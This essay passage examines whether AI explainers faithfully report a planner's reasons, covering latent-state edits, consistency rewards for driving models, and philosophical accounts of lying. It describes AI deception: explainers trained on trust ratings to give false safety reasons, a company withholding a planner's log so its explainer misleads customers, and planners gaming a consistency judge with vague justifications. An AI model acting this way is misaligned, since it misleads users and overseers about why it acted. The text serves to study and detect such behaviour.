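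The accuracy of the planner's learned model is a separate problem. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's model is generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and that it gets less accurate the more a policy differs from the one that collected the training data. This particularly affects answers to "why not left?", because the model's predictions are least reliable for routes the agent rarely takes. An explainer could report such a prediction faithfully and still give the listener a poor idea of what would have happened. The paper also cites a finding that in most domains, searching at decision time doesn't significantly improve performance over the policy network alone. The search tree might therefore contain a real comparison that had little effect on the choice.

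Training the model to predict observations too might make its latent states readable. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added this training to MuZero and found that the model became slightly more accurate, with no qualitative change in behaviour. An engineer could then look at the predicted images, but would still have to test whether the search depends on what they show.

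### Erasing the water at the fork

Suppose that at the original fork (left 12 m and wet, right 10 m and dry) the robot's world model predicts a latent state for each corridor, and a scoring rule turns each state into a number. The explainer outputs "I avoided the wet floor". To check this, an engineer could do the following:

1. Train a linear probe for water on many predicted states, including floors that are wet but dull and floors that are dry but shiny, so that the probe doesn't learn to read glare.
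2. Find the probe's average reading for dry corridors, c (leaving out the constant b, which doesn't affect the edit).
3. Edit the state predicted for the left corridor so that its reading falls to c, with the smallest possible change: z′ = z − ((w · z − c) / ‖w‖²) w.
4. Rerun the scoring and the choice from the edited state, with everything else fixed.

For example, suppose a state has only two numbers, z = (2, 3), the probe has w = (0.6, 0.8), and the target reading is c = 0.6. The current reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, which is 3 above the target. The edit subtracts 3w = (1.8, 2.4), leaving z′ = (0.2, 0.6), which has a reading of 0.6. Taufeeque and colleagues used a minimal edit of this type in their 2024 Sokoban tests.

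The engineer can remove the left corridor's extra length in the same way, so that the planner treats it as 10 m long. The planner turns toward the side with the lower score, and the table shows both scores and the resulting turn if the edits work perfectly.

| Planner | No edit | Water erased | Extra length erased | Both erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 12 and 10: right | 12 and 10: right | 10 and 10: tie | 10 and 10: tie |
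| Water only | 1 and 0: right | 0 and 0: tie | 1 and 0: right | 0 and 0: tie |
| Length plus 5 for water | 17 and 10: right | 12 and 10: right | 15 and 10: right | 10 and 10: tie |

Erasing the water removes the reason to go right for the planner that scores only water, so the explanation passes. The explanation fails for the planner that scores only length, because erasing the water changes nothing there.

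The planner that counts both the water and the extra length is harder to check because its choice is overdetermined, meaning either factor alone would have led to the same turn. Erasing only one of them changes the scores but not the turn.

If the engineer can't read the scores, they can erase both factors and then restore them one at a time. With both erased, the corridors tie. Restoring only the water makes the robot go right again, so the water was sufficient. In the planner that counts only length, the corridors still tie after the water is restored. Each of the three planners therefore produces a different pattern of turns across the four columns, even though all three make the same turn at the unedited fork. An accurate explanation for the overdetermined case would be "either the water or the extra distance alone would have been enough".

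A tie-breaking rule that always favours right would hide these differences. For planners that count length, the engineer can avoid this by making the left corridor 9 m long in the edited state instead of 10 m, so that the robot goes left unless the water stops it. Larger problems also take more tests, because n factors give 2ⁿ combinations to erase, or 1,024 for ten factors. In practice, an engineer would therefore test the factor named in the explanation against the most likely alternatives.

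A Dreamer-type robot doesn't score the corridors at the fork, but its actor gives each action a probability, which can be used instead. If erasing the water lowers the probability of turning right from 99% to 97%, the robot will still almost always turn right. But the log odds fall from 4.6 to 3.5, which shows that the water had an effect.

Real edits are imperfect, so if erasing the water has no effect, the planner may have stored it somewhere else as well. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing the Sokoban agent to follow a worse plan, it usually found a better one and followed it. They suspected that the agent's activations for other squares still conflicted with the edit. The engineer should therefore train a new probe on the edited states to check whether the water is still readable, and repeat the edit whenever a new camera image arrives.

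If erasing the water does change the turn, the edit may have done so by damaging the planner. Taufeeque and colleagues found that very strong edits could make their agent act at random. Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size, as Bush and colleagues did, helps rule this out. Their random edits sent the agent along the long path about 30% of the time, so a 40% success rate in a similar test would be much weaker evidence than it seems.

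### Controls for the explainer

These tests show whether a sentence is true of the planner, but the explainer may have produced a true sentence by luck or because it gives the usual reason. To check, an engineer could collect 200 trips through forks where the left corridor is both wet and longer. A planner that scores only length drives half of them, and one that scores only water drives the other half. The robot turns right every time, so an explainer given only the scene and the turn would name the correct reason 50% of the time on average. Over 200 trips, guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%.

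| Control | What the engineer does | What to expect if the explainer reports the planner's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Trains the same explainer without the planner's internal state | It should do clearly worse than the explainer with access |
| Shuffled latent states | Gives the explainer the internal state from another trip | The text should follow the substituted state, not the visible scene |
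| Swapped planner | Keeps the scene and the turn but changes the planner | The stated reason should change from water to length, or the reverse |

The explainer without access is a better baseline than the theoretical 50%, because the trips may contain clues that the engineer overlooked. For example, one planner's robot might always start a little closer to the wall. An explainer could then score well above 50% without reading anything from the planner, and the engineer could tell because the explainer without access would score just as well.

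Shuffling states between trips can mislead if the trips differ too much. Suppose the substituted state comes from a trip with a dry floor, and the explainer stops mentioning water. The explainer could pass this test by reading only the floor's condition from the state and adding the usual reason. The engineer should therefore also shuffle states between trips with identical scenes but different planners, so that the states differ only in how the planner made its choice.

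Swapping the planner tests this most directly, but if the replacement is a separately trained network, the explainer may fail simply because it can't read the new planner, as the Ministral verbaliser failed with Llama's vectors. To avoid this, the engineer can train the explainer on states from both planners or change only the part of the planner that ranks the options.

The planner's latent state alone may not show why its actor chose an action. Suppose two Dreamer-type actors share a world model and receive exactly the same latent state at a fork. One has learned to avoid water and the other to prefer short routes, and both turn right. An explainer that receives only the latent state has the same evidence in both cases, so the independence argument applies to it as it does to an explainer that sees only behaviour. To tell the two reasons apart at that fork, the explainer would need the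 actor's activations or the results of rerunning the actor with the water erased.

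## Can training or design make explanations match decisions?

Suppose the robot at the fork scores corridors by length, but its explainer outputs "I avoided the wet floor". Engineers can remove the mismatch by changing the explainer so that it outputs "I took the shorter corridor", or by changing the planner so that it avoids wet floors whenever the explainer outputs a commitment to do so. Changing the planner makes later decisions match the text, but it doesn't reveal why the old planner turned right.

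Researchers have tried to make explanations match decisions by rewarding consistency in training, rejecting actions that don't fit the stated plan, passing the decision to the controller as text, and planning in a space already aligned with language.

### Rewarding consistency

Foutter and colleagues first checked whether ordinary reinforcement learning improves a driving model's explanations along with its driving. They compared versions of an Alpamayo model from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers measured which planned path was closer to the human driver's. The planned path's sideways error fell most reliably when the annotator preferred the later explanation, but it also fell in cases where both explanations misdescribed the scene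 or the earlier one was better. The researchers call the link inconclusive, which is fair given that they split 200 judgements into six categories.

They then rewarded consistency directly, using a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It judges whether each of the five pairs in their behavioural definition (such as description and image, or path and justification) is consistent. They trained it on 40,000 decisions, some ordinary and others with an inconsistency they had introduced, for example by swapping in the command from another scene. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each pair as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 decisions, its labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair. For justification and description, however, the researchers told Gemini to compare the justification with the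 image and ignore the written description, so the check can miss a contradiction between the two texts.

The planner's reward was

r = −(path error in metres) + Σ ln Pₑ + (a term for correct formatting),

where Pₑ is Pinocchio's probability that pair e is consistent. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53. If one of them drops to 0.01, the sum is −5.03, so a single clear inconsistency costs as much as 4.5 m of extra path error.

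The table compares planners that were trained from the same starting point. All the training scenes were from the United States, and the planners were tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Reward | Path error | All pairs consistent | Description fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
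| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The reported gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between Pinocchio and the two rewards above it. On American scenes, the gains were about 2 and 17 points. Path error was only 15 cm higher than when rewarding accuracy alone.

Gemini, the judge behind these percentages, also wrote the reference explanations and labelled the training data for the critic, Pinocchio. If Gemini systematically misses certain errors, Pinocchio will have learned to miss them too, and the planner can gain points by making them. The planner trained with Pinocchio is the most exposed to this problem, so the 4-point lead is weak evidence. The 18-point lead is harder to explain away, but the human annotators checked Gemini only on data from before this training, not on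 the trained planner's output.

Gemini is also instructed to count a justification as consistent with the path if it is too vague to make a specific claim about movement. For example, "Proceed with care" fits both braking and accelerating. A planner could therefore raise its score by writing vaguer justifications, and readers could not tell this from the percentages.

Even with a perfect judge, training can make the text and the path agree by changing either one, and the reward for path accuracy discourages large changes to the path. Suppose a car keeps its speed because of its recent motion, but writes that it will slow down for a cyclist. The consistency reward would rise if the car braked, or if it instead wrote "the cyclist is clear of the lane, so I will continue", provided that this fitted the image. The new text would describe the plan more accurately, but the car's recent motion would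 still determine its speed, so the stated reason would still not be the actual one.

An experimenter could find out which change occurred by overwriting the text before and after training and comparing how far the path moves. Foutter and colleagues report no such test on their trained planner. One of their baselines rewarded this kind of dependence by checking whether the planner's path was more probable after its own reasoning than after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. Its consistency was 43.9%, barely higher than when only path accuracy was rewarded, but a consistency score can't show whether the path had come to depend more on the text.

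Foutter and colleagues also tested responses to rare hazards. They used Gemini to add fires, oncoming vehicles and fallen cyclists to 66 scenes, then to judge whether each planner responded appropriately in both its text and its path. Their planner succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%, which they report as a 1.6-fold improvement. This is about five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The planner trained on path accuracy alone also succeeded in three scenes.

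Some projects use rules instead of a judge model. *WorkDrive* (2026) computes the direction of travel from the curvature of the planned path and rewards agreement with the stated command. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) searches the reasoning for a fixed set of verbs and penalises a final command that contradicts them. A fluent but false explanation is less likely to pass such rules than to pass a judge model, but geometry can confirm only the stated action ("I am turning left"), not the reason for it ("because the right lane is closed").

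Rewards that tie reasoning to driving paths may also damage the reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on causal questions was 33.7 percentage points lower than its base model's, while OpenREAD's was only 2.3 points lower. The researchers attribute Alpamayo's larger drop to rewards that link reasoning to ordinary driving paths, since OpenREAD's training graded its answers separately. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and no experiment changed the reward alone.

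### Rejecting actions that don't fit the plan

A filter checks each action before the robot carries it out, without changing the trained model. In *Do What You Say*, a robot arm's model writes a plan such as "pick up the soup", then proposes ten action sequences. A simulator predicts the final image for each sequence. GPT-4o compares the predicted image with the plan, and the robot executes the first sequence that passes.

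This raised success on familiar tasks to between 94% and 97%, and on new combinations of familiar tasks it beat earlier methods by up to 15%. After a change of camera viewpoint and background, the robot succeeded only 45% of the time, though this was still the best result of any method tested. Checking ten sequences took 347 ms. The predictions were almost exact because they came from copies of the simulated test environment. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in these would cause the check to miss some bad actions.

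The filter's reliability also depends on how many of the proposed sequences fit the plan. Suppose 20% fit, and the verifier accepts 95% of those and 5% of the others. For every 100 proposals, it accepts 19 that fit and 4 that don't, so the executed action fits the plan about 83% of the time. If only 1% of proposals fit, the same verifier accepts about 1 that fits and 5 that don't, so the executed action usually doesn't fit the plan.

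Unlike a consistency reward, the filter guarantees that the text has some influence whenever the proposals differ. If the plan had named the butter, the verifier would have rejected sequences that end with the soup in the gripper, so "I picked up the soup because that was the plan" can be a true reason. But the filter checks only outcomes. At the original fork, a robot that planned to "avoid the wet floor" would pass the check by going right, even if its planner had proposed that route only because it was shorter.

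### Passing the decision through text

If a controller receives only text, its action can't depend on anything else, so it would satisfy the strict causal formula by design. But a short command leaves out most of what a driver needs. The command vocabulary of Foutter and colleagues has 7 options for speed and 11 for steering, or 77 combinations, whereas each path consists of 72 numbers. A controller that received only the command could produce at most 77 paths, or 77 distributions of paths if it sampled. Longer texts could carry more detail but take longer to write. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) treats language as a lossy channel and asks whether it is the best medium for every computation once an agent is acting.

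Working systems usually let the controller see the scene as well, and call the language model less often. *RoboThink* (2026) calls its language agent only once every few batches of actions. *TeNet* (Bighashdel and Luck, 2026) uses language just once, to generate a small policy that then runs quickly on numerical inputs. The text specifies the policy's task but can't explain a particular movement.

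A controller that sees the scene can ignore the text. In *Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026), one controller was physically capable of a task with two cubes but largely ignored the language command. A mismatch can also arise before the controller acts. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), a high-level model writes a rationale and then a command for a separate robot policy, and the command may not depend on the rationale even if the policy follows every command.

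*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) comes closest to forcing a driving decision through language. Its language model writes a decision and outputs it as a commitment, which consists of an action (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and a target, such as the speed to reach. A lookup table converts the commitment into a code for the trajectory planner, so none of the language model's internal state reaches the planner through this channel. The planner still receives features of the scene.

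Those features would normally let it ignore the code, because each recorded scene comes with only one path. Zhang and colleagues created extra paths by changing the speed along the recorded route, and discarded any that caused a collision or broke a traffic rule. Each scene then had a different correct path for each permitted decision, and only the commitment showed which one to produce. Without the extra paths, the plan contradicted the stated decision at 25% of moments, up from 2%.

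The full system contradicted itself 1.8% of the time on ten simulated routes, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive, the earlier model it builds on. The size of that gap depends on the categories used, since MindDrive's figure was only 19.8% when the researchers checked just whether the car was yielding, meaning stopping or slowing. In a more convincing test, they forced the commitment to a different value, and the planned path followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Pinocchio's planner still needs this kind of overwriting test.

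Commit2Drive drove slightly better than MindDrive and took about 260 ms per step, 14 ms longer than MindDrive. However, its commitments cover speed but not steering. The car also kept replanning, so its actual movement over the following three seconds differed from the stated decision 52.4% of the time. In SimLingo, another driving model, 49.3% of plans contradicted the model's statements, but only 21.0% of actual movements did. SimLingo's statements were therefore more reliable about the car's actual movement, which is what matters to a passenger who hears "I am slowing down."

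### Planning in a space aligned with language

The planner's latent states could also be comparable with sentences from the start. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, started with a model trained to match videos with descriptions, and left its weights unchanged. They trained a predictor to output, for each candidate movement a, the latent state ẑₐ that this model would assign to a video of the result. A readout B, which is part of the original model, then turns predictions and instructions into vectors of the same kind. The score is

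score(a) = cos(B(ẑₐ), B(ℓ, o)),

where ℓ is the instruction, o is the current image, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The robot carries out the movement with the highest score.

Li and colleagues tested this on 288 simulated tasks in which the robot had to put a particular cube in a particular place. The tasks combined new instructions and images with familiar movements. The planner completed 87% of the tasks, while ten vision-language-action models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations averaged 22%. On a real robot arm, the method completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks. The method requires a large embedding model, though the whole system ran on one consumer graphics card.

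This design makes the planner's objective readable, because the objective is the instruction, and it produces a score for every candidate. Suppose the robot at the fork has the instruction "arrive with dry wheels", and the right corridor scores 0.62 and the left 0.55. The explanation "I went right because the predicted outcome matched the instruction better" is true by construction. Engineers could also compare each predicted future with other sentences, such as "the wheels are wet". Barker and Leonetti's Somniloquy, by contrast, has to learn a translation from latent states that have no prior connection to language.

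The score doesn't show which part of the predicted future produced the match. The left corridor might score lower because the model associates shiny floors with wet wheels, and a single number can't distinguish the effect of shine from the effect of water. A match with "the wheels are wet", like a successful probe, wouldn't show that wetness affected the choice. To test that, engineers would still have to edit the prediction and recompute the score.

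Alignment with language also varies in quality. When Li and colleagues gave the planner the true futures instead of predictions, it completed 93% of the tasks. It completed 33% with a smaller embedding model from the same family and none with another type of video encoder. So a planner can work in a space shared with text and still miss the distinctions that an instruction or explanation depends on.

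The benefit also depends on which part of the planner is expressed in language. *LaLa-World* expresses candidate actions in language, such as "move 2 left and 4 up", but predicts visual latent states and compares them with an image of the goal. An engineer can read what the planner considered doing, but not what it expected to happen. *Grounded World Model* instead represents actions as pictures of the robot arm and makes only the outcomes comparable with text.

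### Kept commitments and discovered reasons

The run-time filter and Commit2Drive both make the decision fit the words. Suppose engineers build the robot at the fork this way, so that when its language model writes "avoid the wet floor", the planner rules out wet corridors. The robot will then take a dry corridor of 18 m over a wet one of 12 m, and a listener can rely on the sentence as a commitment. The sentence now explains the turn, but it doesn't explain why the language model wrote that sentence. The model may have written it only because avoiding water is the usual thing to do.

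Making a robot follow its text also makes it perform worse if the text is wrong. When MindDrive's stated decision and planned path conflicted on recorded drives, Zhang and colleagues found that the statement was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%, judged against the automated driver that produced the recordings. In those cases, forcing the path to follow the statement would usually have replaced a good decision with a bad one. Commit2Drive partly avoids this problem by also retraining the statements, using labels computed from the automated driver's next three seconds of motion.

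Training explanations to match decisions leaves the planner's behaviour unchanged, but it requires examples that contain the planner's real reasons. The labels in Commit2Drive give a correct action, such as "slow down", but no reason for it. Foutter and colleagues' reference explanations do contain reasons, but Gemini wrote them to explain what human drivers had done. Engineers could get better examples from planners with known scoring rules, or by erasing factors inside a learned planner and recording which ones changed its scores. An explainer trained on these examples would still need access to the planner's state, and engineers would have to test it on planners whose reasons were not in its training data.

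## Is an explainer that misdescribes the planner dishonest?

A robot might take a corridor because it is shorter, while its explainer outputs "I avoided the wet floor". The explainer may have guessed because it wasn't given the real reason, or it may have been given the real reason and told to output something more reassuring. Most people would call it dishonest in the second case. Whether it is also dishonest in the first depends on what honesty requires and on whether a language model has beliefs.

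### True, honest, warranted and faithful

*Truthful AI* (2021), which proposes standards for what AI systems say, calls a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods. Philosophers also ask whether a statement is warranted, meaning the speaker has good enough grounds for it.

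Faithfulness concerns only the process behind the decision. The sentence "The planner chose right because of the water" is about that process, so it is true exactly when it is faithful. The table lists five ways an explainer could arrive at this sentence.

| What the explainer goes by | What the planner scored | Faithful | Honest | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guess from the scene, which it believes | Length | No | Yes | No |
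| A guess from the scene, which it believes | Water | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reliable log of the scores, which for once is wrong | Length | No | Yes | Yes |
| An order to cite safety, after reading "length" in a correct log | Length | No | No | No |
| An order to cite safety, after reading "length" in a faulty log | Water | Yes | No | No |

So an explainer can be honest but unfaithful, or dishonest but faithful by accident. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) discusses a human example of the second case, from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner believes his comrade is hiding with his cousins. To mislead the guards, he tells them to look in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied on the traditional definition, under which lying means telling another person something you believe to be false so that they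 will believe it, even if it turns out to be true.

The definition also settles the case of the robot that mistakes a dry, shiny floor for a wet one. If the explainer has only the planner's prediction, "I avoided the wet floor" is an honest mistake about the floor. If the explainer also has a camera image and concludes from it that the floor is dry, the same sentence is dishonest about the floor, even though it roughly reports what the planner computed.

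An explainer can also mislead without stating anything it believes to be false. In the Stanford entry's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She answers that he has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she saw him the night before. An explainer could do the same by outputting "The left corridor is wet" when a user asks why the robot went right. If the corridor is wet, the statement is true and honest, but the user will take it as the planner's reason, which is wrong if the planner scored only length. A check for false statements would pass this answer, so a checker has to test the reason it implies as well as what it states.

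### Finding out what a language model believes

Applying these definitions to a language model requires deciding what counts as its beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) check whether the model answers consistently. They ask it about a fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they treat that answer as the model's belief; otherwise they record that it has no belief. They then give the model a reason to answer falsely, for example by asking it to write a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. They count a clear answer that contradicts the belief as a lie.

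This separates honesty from accuracy, which is whether the belief matches the facts. In a comparison of 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still applies.

An explainer without access to the planner would do well on such a test. If it cites the wet floor every time, its statement matches its belief, so it counts as honest but inaccurate. If it cites the wet floor on one try and length on the next, it has no belief to contradict, so it hasn't lied then either. The test can't distinguish a guess the model keeps repeating from a claim it has grounds for.

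The method is more useful for explainers that do have access. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one of MASK's six categories as giving the model specific facts privately in its instructions and encouraging it to give the user a false account. An engineer could likewise put the planner's scores, 12 for left and 10 for right, in the explainer's instructions and add that customers like to hear about safety. If the explainer then outputs "I avoided the wet floor", it has contradicted information in its instructions, and we can see the problem without a theory of machine belief.

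### Is the guess an innocent error?

On the simplest view, an explainer without access makes honest mistakes. In the Stanford entry's example, a man who claims that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction isn't lying if he believes it, even if there are no weapons. The explainer at the fork likewise has no information that contradicts its sentence.

But people usually excuse a mistake because the speaker had a decent source that turned out to be wrong, and the explainer has no source. *Truthful AI* proposes calling a statement a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and the system could feasibly have recognised this. Engineers can easily tell a language model that it receives no data from the planner. In the earlier example, 30% of the planners that might be driving the robot avoid water, so an explainer that cites water is wrong 70% of the time.

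Citing length instead would be right 70% of the time but might still be negligent. *Truthful AI* notes that a statement that is probably true can still be unacceptable if its wording suggests much more confidence than it deserves. The word "I" adds to that confidence because people usually know something about their own actions that onlookers don't. "I avoided the wet floor" suggests that the speaker made the decision and remembers why, which engineers know is false before the robot makes its first trip.

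### Does it break a norm of assertion?

Philosophers disagree about when it is proper to assert something. Timothy Williamson holds that one must assert only what one knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives some of the evidence. People can respond to almost any assertion with "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know, and a speaker who then admits to not knowing has backed down. Williamson also used lotteries as evidence. Before anyone announces the result, it seems wrong to tell someone flatly "Your ticket lost", even if the odds against the ticket are a million to one.

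The knowledge norm is attractive because it explains what is wrong with a lucky explanation. If the planner does score water, the explainer's guess is true, honest and faithful, but the explainer still should not have asserted it. It could not give a good answer to a user who asked how it knew.

Many philosophers reject Williamson's knowledge norm, including Kvanvig in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*. Vollet (2020) lists truth, belief, reasonable belief and warrant as the main alternatives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* adds that several authors doubt there is only one norm. The choice of norm hardly matters for an explainer that has seen a single turn at the fork. Its guess falls short of knowledge, reasonable belief and warrant, and it breaks the truth norm whenever it is wrong, so only the belief norm would always allow it.

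The choice does matter for an explainer with a long record of the robot's behaviour. In the earlier example, nine right turns and one left turn over a dry floor gave odds of about 75 to 1 that the planner scores length. These odds are enough for a reasonable belief but may not be enough for knowledge, because a planner that only avoids water would occasionally produce the same ten turns by luck, just as a lottery ticket occasionally wins. Under the knowledge norm, the explainer should output "almost certainly because it was shorter".

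Jennifer Lackey argues that what a speaker asserts should be reasonable for them to believe, whether or not they believe it. In her example, a teacher with creationist beliefs teaches her class that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence supports it. She doesn't believe what she asserts, but she seems to be doing her job properly. If Lackey is right that assertions need good grounds but not belief, an explainer whose text reliably follows the planner's scores could make proper assertions even if it believes nothing.

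### Is it indifferent to the truth?

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) distinguished the liar from the bullshitter. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, only whether it has the desired effect. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applied this idea to chatbots, partly on the ground that they are designed to produce text that sounds right.

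The argument looks even stronger for an explainer that has no access to the planner. Such an explainer produces the same text when engineers swap one planner for another. Its training rewarded sentences that resemble people's explanations and did not depend on the planner's reasons.

However, a speaker who can't find out the truth may look the same as one who doesn't care about it, since both would say the same thing whatever the truth was. To tell the two apart, engineers could give the explainer the planner's scores and check whether its explanations change with them. They could also accept "I don't know" as an answer and check whether the explainer ever uses it. Ambsdorf's explaining module comes closer to indifference, because it received the answering module's internal features and seemed to make little use of them. So does the reporter in Christiano and colleagues' vault example that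 can read the predictor's state but outputs what a person would believe.

If an explainer without access to the planner never outputs "I don't know", this may be because its training never rewarded that answer. In that case, the indifference to accuracy lies in how people built the explainer. Ehsan and colleagues openly made this design choice for their rationalizations.

### If language models have no beliefs

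All three views treat the explainer as a speaker. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's definition of stating, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires a speaker to have beliefs about what the words mean and to intend the listener to recognise that meaning. If a language model has no beliefs or intentions, it makes no statements in this sense, so it can't lie, make honest mistakes or break a norm of assertion.

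Loosening the definition of lying doesn't solve this. Seana Shiffrin argues that people lie if they assert something without qualification while agnostic about it. Thomas Carson accepts that a speaker can lie by making a false statement they merely don't believe, if making it in that context amounts to guaranteeing that it's true. An explainer that has no beliefs doesn't believe what it says, but neither does a lift with a faulty recorded announcement. Both philosophers have in mind people who could have formed a belief and didn't.

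*Truthful AI* and *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) avoid the problem by defining lying and deception without referring to the speaker's beliefs. *Truthful AI* defines a lie as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. *AI Deception* defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth.

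Under these definitions, the explainer's training matters. An explainer trained only to imitate sentences people wrote about other robots will produce many falsehoods, but its training did not select them for their effect on the listener. Suppose engineers instead train an explainer by reinforcement learning on customers' ratings of how much they trust the robot. If customers like to hear about safety, it will learn to cite the wet floor because doing so raises trust, regardless of the planner's scores. This explainer meets both definitions, even if it has no beliefs and has never received those scores.

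Neither definition captures everything people mean by "dishonest", but they identify the behaviour that harms listeners. If an explainer only imitates explanations and has no access to the planner, "unwarranted" is a more accurate criticism than "dishonest". It applies whether or not the explanation is true, and engineers can address it by giving the explainer grounds for its claims or changing its wording.

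### Wording that fits the grounds

Suppose a car slows near a crossing, and its explainer has only the camera image and the speed. It could output either "I slowed for the pedestrian" or "The planner slowed the car; a pedestrian is the most likely reason".

"I slowed for the pedestrian" implies that the speaker made the decision and knows the pedestrian was the cause. The longer sentence attributes the decision to the planner, states as fact only what the explainer can observe, and marks the reason as an inference. The explainer needs weaker grounds to offer the reason as an inference than to state it as fact, because moving from "p" to "probably p" replaces the original claim with a weaker one (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

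An explainer still needs some evidence to call a reason "most likely", because that is a claim about probabilities, and an explainer that gives the usual reason by default can get it wrong. At the fork, where 70% of the possible planners score length, "The wet floor is the most likely reason" would be false. The phrase can also mislead when it is true. If the chances are 40% for the pedestrian, 35% for a red light further ahead and 25% for a bend, the pedestrian is the most likely reason but probably not the real one. The explainer would serve the listener better by saying, "The planner slowed. I have no record of why, but there is a pedestrian at the crossing."

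If the explainer can read the planner's state, and engineers have confirmed that the car would have kept its speed with the pedestrian erased from that state, the explainer should drop the hedge. The statement "The planner slowed for the pedestrian" is then warranted and more informative than the hedged version.

Users can also ask follow-up questions. *Truthful AI* suggests this to get more out of a system that reliably avoids obvious falsehoods, for example by asking it whether an independent auditor would judge its last answer misleading. A useful question for a hybrid agent is "Did you read that from the planner, or infer it from the scene?" Engineers know the answer from the system's design, so they can check the explainer's reply.

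### A spokesperson kept in the dark

A company can keep its explainer from giving an embarrassing reason by withholding that reason from it. Suppose the engineers know that the company's delivery robots choose routes by length alone. Customers worry about slips, so the company connects the explainer to the camera but not to the planner's log, which would be easy to supply. The explainer outputs "I avoided the wet floor" and has no data that contradicts this. The planner outputs only movements, and the engineers never speak to customers. No component lies, yet the customers come to believe something that the company knows is false.

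*Truthful AI* describes a human version of this problem, in which a company's spokesperson tells the public something that she believes but her colleagues know is false. People might then say that the company lied, although she didn't. The paper uses the example to show a gap in any rule that requires only honesty: a complex AI system could output a falsehood even though no identifiable part of it said something it didn't believe. The paper also objects that a developer could satisfy such a rule by giving the system false beliefs and deploying it where those beliefs mislead people most.

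The philosopher Kirk Ludwig uses the term "proxy agency" for cases in which something that one person does counts as something that another person or a group does. A spokesperson's announcement counts as her group's because an arrangement gives her that role, much as a signature can count as a firm's agreement to a contract. The explainer's role also comes from an arrangement, but the planner is not a party to it. The company set up the arrangement and presents the explainer's text to its customers, so if the explainer is anyone's spokesperson, it is the company's.

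Lackey holds that a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive in doing so. According to the Stanford entry, she counts an individual's intention to conceal information as an intention to be deceptive. The delivery company seems to meet these conditions. It makes the statement through the explainer, the people who run the robots know it is false, and they withheld the log to hide the real reason. Changing the wording to "The wet floor is the likeliest reason" wouldn't excuse the company, because the hedge implies that nobody has better information.

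The company wouldn't be lying if the planner were a neural network and nobody had found out what it responds to, because the company would have no contrary belief, though it might be negligent. The case is harder if only one engineer knows that the planner ignores water, and the designer who writes the explainer's instructions doesn't know this and never meets the engineer. On Lackey's account, a group believes something only if enough of the members who matter believe it, so this company doesn't lie either, although its customers are just as badly misinformed. Under the standard in *Truthful AI*, the company would still be accountable if the system as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood. That seems right, because otherwise companies would benefit from keeping their teams apart.

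When the explainer gives the wrong reason for a decision, the planner is usually not like a colleague who knows the truth, so the comparison doesn't show that the hybrid agent itself is lying. A planner that scores length contains the numbers 12 and 10, but it needn't contain any representation of the fact that it chooses by length. Without one, nothing inside the agent contradicts "I avoided the wet floor" in the way that a colleague's knowledge contradicts a spokesperson's false statement.

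It is more plausible that a hybrid agent lies about its plans than about its reasons. If the planner has stored a right turn and the explainer produces "I will go left", one part of the agent represents the opposite of what another part outputs. The best-known dispute over whether a hybrid agent lies is mostly about plans.

### How Cicero's plans controlled its messages

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their moves at once. Promises aren't binding, and good players often break them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, an agent built at Meta that negotiates in English. In 40 online games against people, it sent 5,277 messages and averaged more than twice its opponents' score.

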